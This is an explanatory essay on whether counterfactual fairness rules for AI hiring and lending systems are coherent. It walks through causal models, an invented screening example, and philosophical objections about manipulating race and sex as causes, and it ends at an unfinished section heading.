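# Are counterfactual rules about forbidden influences on AI decisions coherent?

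## How a rule against an influence is written as a counterfactual

Employers may not let race affect whom they hire, and lenders may not let sex affect who gets credit. Organisations that use software for such decisions usually want it to follow the same rules. A *forbidden-influence rule* requires that a named feature not affect a system's output, or not affect it in certain ways. These features are mostly *protected categories*, meaning social categories, such as race or sex, on which decisions may not be based.

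Lawyers and computer scientists both define "influence" with a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened in the same case had something about it been different. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) translates these words into a condition of causal irrelevance. European directives compare a person's treatment with how another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation", as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) sets out. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes a more direct statement from an American appeals court, which ruled that such cases turn on whether the employer would have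 treated the worker the same way if only the worker's race had changed.

Since 2017 researchers have had a mathematical version of the question "Would the decision have been the same had this applicant been of another race or sex?", and they now use it widely to test machine-learning systems. Critics object that the question may have no clear meaning, because no one could change a person's race or sex while keeping the rest of the person's life the same. If they are right, many rules written for AI systems don't forbid anything definite.

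### What a correlation test misses

Take the rule "the screener must not be influenced by race", where the screener is a program that scores job applications and invites the high scorers to interview. The cheapest check compares invitation rates. *Demographic parity*, one of the oldest fairness criteria in machine learning, requires them to be equal:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

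Here A is the applicant's group and Ŷ is the decision, where 1 means an invitation. Anyone with a record of past decisions can run this check without a theory of how the applicants came to have their characteristics.

Acceptance rates can differ between groups even when the people deciding treat like applications alike, and can match even when they don't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss at length the textbook case of graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, add that when group and true outcome are correlated for unobjectionable reasons, demographic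 parity, which requires equal rates across groups, rules out even a perfect predictor.

Interview rates can also match when group membership affects every decision. Suppose the screener interviews the better half of group 0 and the worse half of group 1. Half of each group gets an interview, so parity holds exactly. But if the two groups are equally able, every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been in the other group with the same ability.

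A more sophisticated statistic does not solve this problem. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) described two scenarios that have different causal structures and seem to call for different verdicts, and proved that the joint distribution of group, outcome and score is identical in both. Any test computed from that distribution therefore gives the same result for both, so telling them apart requires a claim about what causes what. Kilbertus, Carulla and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that most fairness criteria at the time were tests of this kind.

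### Computing what would have happened

A *structural causal model* supplies that claim. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. It can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The equations are more like assignments than algebra. Y = 2X means that X produces Y, and it can't be rearranged to mean that Y produces X.

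With such a model, one can distinguish observing a variable from setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Forcing the needle is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. An intervention that sets A to the value a is written do(A = a). Mathematically, it replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves every other equation unchanged.

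That last clause depends on an assumption called *modularity*, which is that each mechanism, represented in the model by an equation, can change without changing the other mechanisms. The values of downstream variables may still change, because the untouched equations pass the new value on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote the philosopher James Woodward's wording, that "distinct mechanisms should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another". In the Berkeley case, one equation gives department from sex and a second gives admission from sex and department. Modularity lets an analyst imagine sending everybody to mathematics while varying the sex reported on the form, and so calculate a "direct" effect of sex on admission. Critics deny that social categories meet the assumption, because they think much of what such a diagram lists as an effect of sex is part of what makes sex a social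 status.

An intervention describes what happens to a population. A counterfactual concerns one case about which something is already known, and computing it takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors of this case from what is known about it (the literature calls this *abduction*).
2. Change the variable, by replacing its equation with the new value (*action*).
3. Recompute everything downstream with the inferred background factors held fixed (*prediction*).

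Step 1 makes the answer specific to this person. Without it, the calculation would give the prospects of a random member of the other group.

A rule could instead use only interventions, requiring that do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) yield the same invitation rate. The back-to-front ranking above passes this test too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) object in *Counterfactual Fairness* that such a rule constrains only an average. A system could treat half of the people much worse because of their group and the other half much better, and the effects would cancel out. They add that anyone who says this isn't happening in a given system is making a counterfactual claim.

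### The 2017 definition

Kusner and colleagues therefore put the requirement at the level of the individual. Let A be the protected category, X the other observed features, U the background factors and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ with a subscript for the prediction that the three steps yield when they set A to the value in the subscript. A predictor has *counterfactual fairness* if, for a person whose category is a and whose other features are x,

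$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. To the right of the bars stand the facts about the actual person, the same on both sides, and they serve for step 1. The subscripts differ: the left side leaves the person's category as it is, and the right side switches it. In words, the prediction for this person would have had the same distribution had their category been different, with all consequences of that change carried through.

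Kusner and colleagues describe the test as "changing A while holding things which are not causally dependent on A constant". Readers often misread the last part. Anything that A does affect has to change with it. If A is group membership, and it affects schooling, which in turn affects exam marks, then the counterfactual applicant has different marks.

The definition does not require accuracy. A coin flip satisfies it, as Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. It also takes as given which categories deserve protection. Predicting only from things that A does not affect is enough to satisfy it, though in many real problems few if any recorded features qualify. The definition remains in use almost unaltered. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) extends it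 from single predictions to sets of plausible outcomes. The method evaluates each person under every value of A and combines the results with an operation that does not depend on their order, such as the mean, so the answer cannot depend on which value was the real one.

### One applicant, two verdicts

A small invented screener shows what the definition does. Group A is 0 or 1. Each applicant has a qualification Q, say a test mark. Each application also carries a name from which a decision-maker can infer the group; a cue of that sort is a *signal*. The equations are:

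- Q = 60 − 10A + U
- N = A
- score = Q − 5N

The screener invites anyone who scores 60 or more. U stands for everything besides group that affects an applicant's score. Members of group 1 lose ten points before they apply, perhaps through worse schools, and the screener takes off another five because of their names.

The first applicant belongs to group 1 and has a mark of 62. Step 1 gives U = 12, since 62 = 60 − 10 + 12. Step 2 sets A to 0. Recomputing in step 3 raises the mark to 72, lowers the name cue to 0 and gives a score of 72, compared with the actual score of 57. Intervening on the name alone, with group and mark unchanged, gives a score of 62. The second applicant, also from group 1, has a mark of 55, so U = 5.

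| Applicant | Actual score | Only the name changes | Group changes, with all its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A = 1, U = 12) | 57, no invitation | 62, invitation | 72, invitation |
| Second (A = 1, U = 5) | 50, no invitation | 55, no invitation | 65, invitation |

For the first applicant both calculations show that the decision would have been different. For the second they disagree. On the name-only reading of the rule, group had no influence on the decision, because a different name would not have earned this person an interview. On the full reading it had a decisive influence. No fact about the screener or the applicant is in dispute between the two; they part over what "had the applicant belonged to the other group" supposes. (A rule that covered scores as well as invitations would catch the five-point name penalty in both rows.)

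On a third reading, the most literal, we change only the entry for group and hold everything else fixed, including the name. This screener's inputs don't include an entry for group, so no one's score changes. The same is true of every system from which the builders have removed that column.

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, find the same split in discrimination testing generally. Clara, a researcher and mother, has published 12 papers and is denied tenure, as is Mike, who also has 12. If Clara is compared with Mike, all else being equal, the claim of discrimination fails. But if motherhood reduces the number of papers a researcher publishes, the right comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure, in which case the claim succeeds. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not endorse either comparison. Economists have an equivalent pair of terms, which *Recent Contributions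 to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) takes from work by Bohren, Hull and Imas. *Direct* discrimination is treating people with the same signals differently, and *total* discrimination is treating people of the same underlying type differently.

Machine learning researchers often confuse the readings. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) take the 2017 criterion to assume that everything about the individual except race stays the same. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as keeping all non-protected attributes constant, and the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes measures built on it in similar terms. But the formula allows other attributes to change when the protected one does. As *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually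 Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly explains, changing an applicant's sex can also change the entrance exam score, since the applicant might have met different barriers at school.

The slip affects what people report. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of language models that summarise résumés for hiring, changes only the names, finds that scores move, and counts this as a violation of counterfactual fairness. This shows that names affect scores, but as a test of the 2017 criterion it leaves out every other route by which group might affect the score. Some recent work is more careful with labels. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralises features that stand in for the protected category, measures the change in the decision, and presents this as a narrower question that needs no causal model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual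 Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses flipping the protected entry alone only as a baseline, and warns that it ignores causal propagation. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) objects that changing race while holding postcode constant can describe a kind of person who is rarely or never found in a segregated country.

### What it takes to meet the full criterion

Suppose the builders of the screener remove the penalty for names, so that the score is Q. Changing an applicant's name no longer changes the score, so the rule holds for everyone on the name-only reading. The full criterion still fails for the second applicant, who scores 55 and is not invited, but would have scored 65 and been invited as a member of group 0. This is because Q reflects the ten points the applicant lost before applying.

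Rescoring Q alone usually fails too, because a change of group moves Q by ten points and the score moves with it. The exceptions are unusual scores, such as one that uses only the last digit of Q. The score Q + 10A does work. When we substitute the equation for Q, the two 10A terms cancel, leaving 60 + U. The first applicant gets 72 and the second 65, and each would have got the same score in the other group.

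To compute Q + 10A, however, the screener needs A. On the full reading, then, a builder whose system may not be influenced by race has to give the system race as an input. This is consistent because the criterion restricts the net effect of race, not its presence among the inputs. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and to have accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to buy red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by colour alone overcharges that group, even though it doesn't use race. In a linear model, an insurer that predicts accidents from colour and race together gets a prediction that depends only on aggression, because the term for race cancels the effect of the group's preference for red cars.

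Kusner and colleagues did the same with the records of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect college grades and entrance exam scores, so they predicted each from race and sex, subtracted the prediction, and used the remainders to forecast first-year law grades. The loss of accuracy was modest: the typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, grades and scores, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Leaving out race and sex did not achieve counterfactual fairness with respect to race, at least under the causal model they had postulated.

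A lawyer may still object. Álvarez and Ruggieri report that people have taken direct discrimination in European law to depend on whether the protected category is an input to the model. By that standard, the score Q + 10A breaks the rule and Q does not, which is the reverse of the result under the full criterion.

### Four complaints under one word

Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual approaches to fairness "can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are". The word "incoherent", or something close to it, is common in this debate and covers at least four different complaints. These need to be separated because a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

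A counterfactual rule may be *undefined*, meaning that the sentence about the other group has no truth value. The screener's equations return 72 for the first applicant whatever A stands for. If nothing would count as this same person having belonged to the other group, that 72 is calculated correctly but describes nothing. More data or a better algorithm would not help. Kasirzadeh and Smart raise this objection when they argue that social categories mostly cannot be manipulated in the way such a counterfactual supposes.

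The counterfactual may be *ambiguous*, with several readings that give different verdicts, as they do for the second applicant. Kasirzadeh and Smart also make this charge in the same paper. On a rival theory, whether a counterfactual is true depends on the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its supposition holds. They point out that similarity is vague, so different orderings of the worlds yield contradictory judgments. Strictly speaking, this is in tension with the charge that the sentence has no truth value, since here it has one on each reading. Ambiguity is also much easier to repair, because whoever writes the rule can say which reading they mean, though they must then justify the choice.

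A rule can be clear and still *off target*, testing something other than the wrong it was meant to prevent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that sex discrimination is wrong because of what it means socially to be a woman or a man, and that this distinguishes it from an employer's irrational dislike of some physical feature. If they are right, a test that isolates the response to sex features measures the wrong thing. The risk exists even if their view of sex is mistaken. A name-only test does not address the grievance of someone who lost ten points at school, and someone who wants the screener to judge present skill, however acquired, will think the full criterion forbids too much.

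Last, a rule may be *untestable*, meaning that it is clear and aimed at the right thing but impossible to check. Suppose that U is spread symmetrically around zero, and replace the equation for qualifications by Q = 60 − 10A + (1 − 2A)U. Group 0 still has marks of 60 + U. Group 1 now has marks of 50 − U, which have the same distribution as 50 + U, so every table of marks stays the same. So would the results of every experiment that assigned people to groups at random, if anyone could run one. But the marks that individual applicants would have had in the other group change. An applicant from group 1 with a mark of 62 now has U = −12, and would have had a mark of 48 in group 0. The applicant with 55 would still have had 55. Under the original screener, neither of them would have got an interview in either group, and the violations in the last column of the table disappear.

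The rival equation is implausible because it implies that the people with the highest marks in one group would have had the lowest marks in the other. Milder versions, in which a person's two possible marks are only loosely related, are plausible. Silva shows that whether a predictor is counterfactually fair can depend on how strongly the two marks are related, which no experiment reveals. The counterfactual is not *identified*, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions do not fix it to a single value. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, calling the untestable parts of such a model conjectures. The statistician Philip Dawid, whose critique both papers cite, is harsher and calls assumptions of this kind "metaphysical".

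## The objection that a change of race or sex names no definite intervention

If the words "had this applicant been of another race" have no truth value, a rule built on them forbids nothing. The statistician Paul Holland gave the best-known argument for that conclusion decades before anyone wrote such rules for software. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) defined the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, compared with an alternative c, as

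$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

The first term is the outcome u would show under t, and the second is the outcome the same unit would show under c. Nobody can observe both, but the subtraction makes sense only if the unit could have received either t or c. Holland therefore counted something as a cause only if an experimenter could "in principle" assign it as a treatment, a position summarized by the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

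A treatment that is possible in principle counts as a cause even if the experiment would be cruel or unaffordable. Holland excluded race and sex because they are attributes, and a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. He compared three explanations of a student's good exam result. "She was coached by her teacher" is a clear causal claim, because she could have gone without coaching. "She studied for it" is doubtful, since an experimenter can't easily impose a voluntary activity. "She is a woman" fails as a causal claim, and Holland took it to mean only that women did better on the exam than men.

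Under that translation, "because she is a woman" can only describe a difference between groups, so a forbidden-influence rule against decisions made "because she is a woman" can only ban differences between groups. This reduces the rule to demographic parity, which a screener can satisfy while ranking one group's applicants in reverse order of merit.

### Does it matter that nobody can run the experiment?

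Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Race is a necessary property of a person, so a person could not have been of another race. Counterfactuals that suppose otherwise are therefore never true, except in the trivial sense in which logicians let anything follow from an impossibility. The effect of race on a person is then undefined, and since every cause must have a defined effect, race is not a cause.

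Some critics reject the last premise. Glymour and Glymour (2014) hold that race is a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Marcellesi points out that Holland also refused to count a child's achievement in primary school as a cause, although it plainly affects which secondary school the child attends. These replies may show that race is a cause, but they don't help someone writing a counterfactual rule, who needs the counterfactual itself to have a truth value.

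Other replies defend the counterfactual. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, notes that governments can restrict cigarette advertising but have no legal or educational measure that stops people smoking. Researchers still estimate the effect of smoking on cancer, and the estimate is useful because if smoking had no effect on cancer, a tax on cigarettes would not reduce cancer either. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, though no one can stop the plates. They think the alternative to being born with two X chromosomes is just as easy to specify, namely being born with an X and a Y.

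These examples show that a counterfactual can be meaningful even when nobody can bring it about. Holland's phrase "in principle" already allowed for that, and the examples don't answer the claim about identity, because a smoker who had never smoked would still be the same person. Marcellesi disputes that claim, arguing that a state of affairs can be possible even if no possible experiment would produce it, so the slogan should be "No causation without counterfactual states". Marcellesi also describes an experiment that would assign race. Thirty days after conception, scientists randomly give embryos new genes and new mothers, and so determine both the biological and the social factors that make up a person's race. The experiment would be monstrous and is beyond present technology, but it would break no law of nature.

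Marcellesi concedes one exception. If race is a matter of ancestry, meaning who one's biological parents are, the experiment does not assign race. Holland's objection is strongest here. On a common view in philosophy, due to Saul Kripke, nobody could have had different biological parents. If race is ancestry and Kripke is right, no possible world contains this applicant with another race. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, "had she been of another race, the decision would have been the same" is then true for every screener, even one that rejects everyone of her race, so no screener could break the rule. Some philosophers avoid this result by also considering impossible worlds, but a legislator who meant race in this sense would do better to word the rule differently.

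Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the debate should be about whether race could vary while an applicant's other properties stayed the same, rather than about personal identity. If so, we could separate the influence of race from that of everything that goes with it, whether or not the applicant in the comparison was strictly the same person.

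### Many interventions with different effects

According to Weinberger, the problem on most conceptions of race is that there are too many possible interventions. One could change a person's appearance, what the people around them believe, or the society they live in. Each would be a different experiment with different results. Sex has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* considers the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring and pay. The claim might be about an operation that changes an applicant's sex and leaves her qualifications unchanged or, more plausibly, about a change in what the employer believes about her sex.

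Spirtes and Scheines (2004) called such cases ambiguous manipulations. The usual example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose someone has 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. Removing 20 units of either brings the total from 200 to 180, but removing LDL lowers the risk while removing HDL raises it. So the effect of "setting total cholesterol to 180" depends on how one does it.

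Racial categories group together people with different histories. "Black" in American income statistics covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated because immigration policy selects for education, and the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families were long denied property and schooling. Supposing that a white applicant had been Black does not specify which of these histories the applicant would have had.

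The invented screener from the previous section can show how much this matters. Its threshold is 60, and members of group 1 lose ten points before they apply and five more for their names. Suppose that they lose four of the ten because teachers react to how a child looks, and six because of the neighbourhoods where families of that group live.

| What changes | First applicant (actual score 57) | Second applicant (actual score 50) |
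|---|---|---|
| The name on the form | 62, invitation | 55, no invitation |
| Appearance from birth, with the same family and name | 61, invitation | 54, no invitation |
| Genes, family and name, from before birth | 72, invitation | 65, invitation |
| The society, so that group 1 suffers no disadvantage anywhere | 72, invitation | 65, invitation |

In the last row the applicants still belong to group 1, so it may not describe a change of group at all. Every row describes a definite intervention, but the phrase "had the applicant belonged to group 0" doesn't specify which.

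Pearl developed a reply to arguments of this kind in a dispute about obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same body mass index with different chances of survival. Pearl answers that do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal change, in which nature sets the variable to x and leaves everything else intact, and not for a change in diet or exercise. Similarly, one can alter the pressure in a tyre only through the volume, temperature or amount of gas, but the effect of the pressure on how bumpy the road feels doesn't depend on which of them one used.

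This is a good answer for tyres, because physics defines pressure independently of the ways of changing it. For obesity, Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy, and that a proper description would list many factors whose joint effect a model could represent. People disagree about what belongs on that list for race, so "change race and nothing else" is a definite instruction only for someone who already knows what race includes.

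In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) explicitly extends the defence to race. Even when no one can manipulate a variable, its effect limits what practical measures can achieve through it. Suppose a diet lowers cholesterol by a units, and each unit lost adds b years of life. If the diet works only through cholesterol, it adds ab years, and if b is zero, no such diet will help. So b is informative even if nobody can set cholesterol directly. The same reasoning could apply to race, but we would first have to know which measures work by changing race. A new name on an application form doesn't change the applicant's race, though giving an embryo other genes and another mother might.

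Pearl accepts that when a supposition covers several distinct actions, such as painting a wall "red or blue", the counterfactual yields a range of values. That range can be enough to show that a decision broke the rule, even if the rule is ambiguous. In the table, the range for the first applicant is 61 to 72, so the decision would have been different on every reading. The range for the second is 54 to 65, which crosses the threshold, so the answer depends on the reading.

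### What the category is, and which world is closest

Kasirzadeh and Smart sort the difficulties into two groups, one of which concerns what race is. They distinguish three positions: that races are biological kinds with a geographical origin, that there are no races, and that races are real but made by social forces and hierarchies of power. A counterfactual about someone's race can't presuppose that there are no races. They add that a socially constructed category has a purpose, the fight against injustice, and "arguably" can't be varied apart from that purpose. This leaves only the biological view, so anyone who uses the counterfactual is committed to a theory that Kasirzadeh and Smart regard as scientifically outdated.

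The step about social construction is weak. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves say constructivists hold that historical events and political power produced these categories, and that those events could have been very different, which is already a counterfactual about race. If a society sorts people by appearance and ancestry, it makes sense to ask what would have happened if it had sorted this person differently. The answer depends on how and when the sorting would have changed, so the counterfactual is underspecified, but showing that it has no truth value would take a further argument. Someone who denies that races exist can also keep most of the rule by rewriting it to refer to what employers believe.

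The other group of difficulties comes from judging counterfactuals by the closest possible worlds. Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss a standard example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." A world in which the wire failed looks far more like ours than one in which civilisation ended, so the theory seems to give the wrong answer. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a ranking that handles the case. It gives first priority to avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature, then to matching our world perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, then to avoiding small breaches, and last to approximate resemblance. The world with the failed wire requires an extra small breach and gains only approximate resemblance, because pressing the button still leaves traces, so the holocaust world is closer.

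Kasirzadeh and Smart imagine Nora, a Latina applicant who is turned down for a loan. On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds in which she is not Latina match ours for as long as possible and then depart from it slightly. If being Latina is a matter of how the lender's file classifies her, the departure can come on the day she applies. If it is a matter of how other people have treated her, the departure has to come in childhood. If it is a matter of descent, the departure has to come before she was conceived. We can't use the ranking to decide where the departure comes until we have defined the category, so most of the difficulty in identifying the closest worlds comes from the difficulty of defining the category. Some vagueness would remain even then, since a different childhood could have gone in many ways.

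Causal models don't remove the need for that decision. Pearl bases similarity on the causal picture that people share, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions have different pictures. They end with ten kinds of choice that anyone who uses such counterfactuals should make explicit. One is whether the claim about Nora keeps its truth value when the analyst moves from closest worlds to a causal model. The claim can keep or lose a truth value only if it has one, so their practical advice fits the view that such counterfactuals are ambiguous better than it fits their talk of incoherence.

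### Comparisons without cases

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) list the agnosticism that Tolbert defended in 2024 alongside Holland's scepticism. Tolbert's position is a claim about knowledge. It is reasonable to withhold judgment when many unmeasured factors could explain the link between a supposed cause and an outcome. Tolbert holds that this is always so with race, both because of the ambiguity just described and because some combinations of race and circumstance hardly ever occur.

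To estimate an effect from records, one compares people who differ in A but are alike in the other relevant respects X. This requires what statisticians call *positivity*:

$$P(A=a \mid X=x) > 0$$

for every group a and every set of circumstances x. If only one racial group is poor in some region, no comparison there can separate the effects of race from those of poverty. Under American slavery the law itself kept some combinations empty. In today's segregated cities they are merely rare, since there are wealthy Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones, but a data set may contain few or none.

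One objection is that poverty and neighbourhood are consequences of race, so an analyst who wants the whole effect of race should not hold them fixed. The analyst need only hold fixed things like age, which occur in every combination with race. Tolbert answers that wealth and neighbourhood also help to create and maintain racial groups, so causation runs both ways. If that is right, the usual causal diagrams are wrong, because they allow no loops.

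Even if the whole argument succeeds, it makes the counterfactual untestable without making it meaningless. It also has less force for the part of the question that concerns software, because anyone with access to the screener can submit an application with any combination of name, address and mark, however rare, and see the score. Missing cases do prevent us from learning what mark this applicant would have had after growing up in the other group.

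### Naming the intervention

The philosopher James Woodward resolves ambiguity by naming the intervention and making causal claims about race only relative to it. The screener's owner could adopt the rule that replacing an applicant's name with one common in the other group must not change the decision. People can understand that rule and find violations of it without settling what race is.

Weinberger accepts the remedy but calls it only a first step, because the named intervention must also be a suitable test for discrimination. Marcellesi's embryo experiment is fully specified, but it tests whether a candidate would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race. After such a life she might never have applied, so the experiment doesn't answer someone who asks whether an employer discriminated against her last week. Dong makes suitability part of the definition in *Well-Defined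 Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, where an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Whoever writes a rule must then first decide which effect is objectionable, and causal theory doesn't settle that.

It is also unclear how specific an intervention has to be. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), replying to VanderWeele and other critics, complain that epidemiologists demand well-defined interventions without making clear what an intervention is. Even "replace the name" may not be specific enough, because if some names also suggest a social class, the result may depend on which name one chooses.

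Even if we can name an intervention, it may not be able to leave everything else as it was. Weinberger describes an extreme case in which nobody's group could change without all their other properties changing too. It would then arguably make no sense to ask whether the group or something else had made the difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe that sex is close enough to this case that the usual causal diagrams don't work for it.

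## The objection that a social category cannot be separated from its effects

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argued that counterfactual tests of discrimination rest on a mistake about what race is. This would remain a problem even if an experimenter could change a person's race as easily as a name on a form, which would remove Holland's objection. Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, holds that race is a social arrangement, not a trait that someone could change in isolation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) developed this into an objection to causal models in machine learning. They argued that these models treat parts of a category as its effects.

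### Causing something and being part of it

A *constitutive relation* holds between a thing and whatever makes it the thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, so they don't cause it. Causes usually come before their effects, as when a thrown rock breaks a window, whereas a thing and its constituents exist at the same time. People confuse the two relations because either can explain why something happened. If a wine glass breaks when a spoon hits it, the blow caused the break, but the glass also broke because it was fragile, and its fragility consists in how its molecules are arranged.

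Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the distinction with religion, since most people already accept that a religion consists of shared beliefs and practices. Suppose an analyst wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome, such as getting a job. The analyst also records who believes in the resurrection of Christ, who accepts that the pope is infallible and who attends Sunday Mass. To include these in a causal diagram, the analyst must draw arrows either from the beliefs and practices to "Catholic" or from "Catholic" to them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both options because belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is. The belief doesn't produce a separate state of being Catholic, and no such state exists beforehand to produce the belief. An analyst who changes "Catholic" while holding the belief fixed is therefore changing what the word means.

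Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that individuals vary. A Catholic may not have attended Mass since the age of six, and a researcher can easily describe such a person to an employer. Their claim is about Catholicism as an institution. Suppose all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays. In the causal diagram this changes one variable, and under modularity "Catholic" keeps its arrows to infant baptism, papal infallibility and everything else. But Catholicism might have become a different religion, and we couldn't use the old diagram to predict how employers would treat its members. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open whether any particular belief is constitutive of Catholicism, and claim only that a constitutive belief can't vary independently of the category.

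### From religion to sex and race

Pearl's fuller diagram of the Berkeley admissions has arrows from an applicant's sex to career objectives and to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that in our society mathematics is "a male-y thing", and that this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If an analyst calculates admission rates for a world where women and men apply to mathematics equally often, the analyst is assuming that sex would mean the same in that world as in ours.

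The invented screener contains a similar assumption. If we delete the ten points that members of group 1 lose before they apply, the equations still deduct five for their names. But the builders may have penalised those names only because they associated the group with low marks. If group 1 had never fallen behind at school, the builders might not have penalised its names.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the categories "white" and "Black" and made certain physical features their markers. On this view, looking for the effect of race alone is like looking for the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after setting aside history, language and institutions, which would leave little to vary except the label.

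The 2019 article takes its title from "White Like Me", a 1984 sketch on the American television programme *Saturday Night Live*. In it, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shop worker gives him a free newspaper. When the last Black passenger gets off a bus, the others start a party with music and drinks. A banker lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

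The sketch is a comic version of an *audit study*, an experiment that sends a decision-maker matched cases differing only in a signal. Suppose Murphy returns to the shop without make-up, dressed and speaking as before, and has to pay for the newspaper. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the counterfactual is then true, but denies that its truth makes the shop worker's behaviour discriminatory. If a shop worker charged only customers with freckles, those customers would also have got a free newspaper had they looked different, but we would call the shop worker odd or mean rather than discriminatory. We recognise discrimination in Murphy's case because we know what being Black or white means in the United States.

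Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced this term for concepts, such as chivalry, that both describe and judge an act. To apply one, a person needs to know how a particular society works and have a view about what is right. Suppose a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts, and employers reject the man more often. The applicants match on every listed point except sex, but whether the employers discriminated depends on what one thinks they may fairly expect men and women to wear.

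Kohler-Hausmann makes the same point about the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian American man who wasn't from a disadvantaged background and had a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance above 36% if Harvard had treated him as white, and above 95% if it had treated him as African American. Kohler-Hausmann replies that even if those figures are right, they don't settle whether Harvard did anything wrong.

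These examples support the complaint that counterfactual tests measure the wrong thing. They don't show that the counterfactuals are undefined, because each example depends on our knowing what would have happened. Kohler-Hausmann makes that complaint too, elsewhere in the article, calling it "nonsensical" to ask someone to change race and otherwise stay the same person. The 2020 appeal to modularity is the more careful argument for this stronger complaint.

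### The argument step by step

With some simplification of the version that Mossé and colleagues reconstruct, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person suffers direct discrimination only if their protected category caused the worse treatment.
2. In a causal model, it must be possible to intervene on each variable without thereby intervening on another.
3. Socially constructed categories such as race and sex don't meet this condition, because names, schooling and other social facts are part of them.
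4. So causal models cannot represent discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues add a necessary assumption to the argument, that the model includes the constituents as well as the category. A diagram containing only "sex" and "invitation" satisfies modularity whatever sex consists of. But in practice, researchers usually need the constituents. Researchers who swap names need a variable for names, and those who want to hold education fixed need one for the applicant's college. Having attended a women's college such as Barnard is arguably part of one's gender.

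Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't believe the opening premise, that discrimination is a causal relation of this kind. They can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that "because of race" must call for another sort of explanation. Anyone who wants to keep the causal definition has to find a fault in a later step.

### Must the category have caused the treatment?

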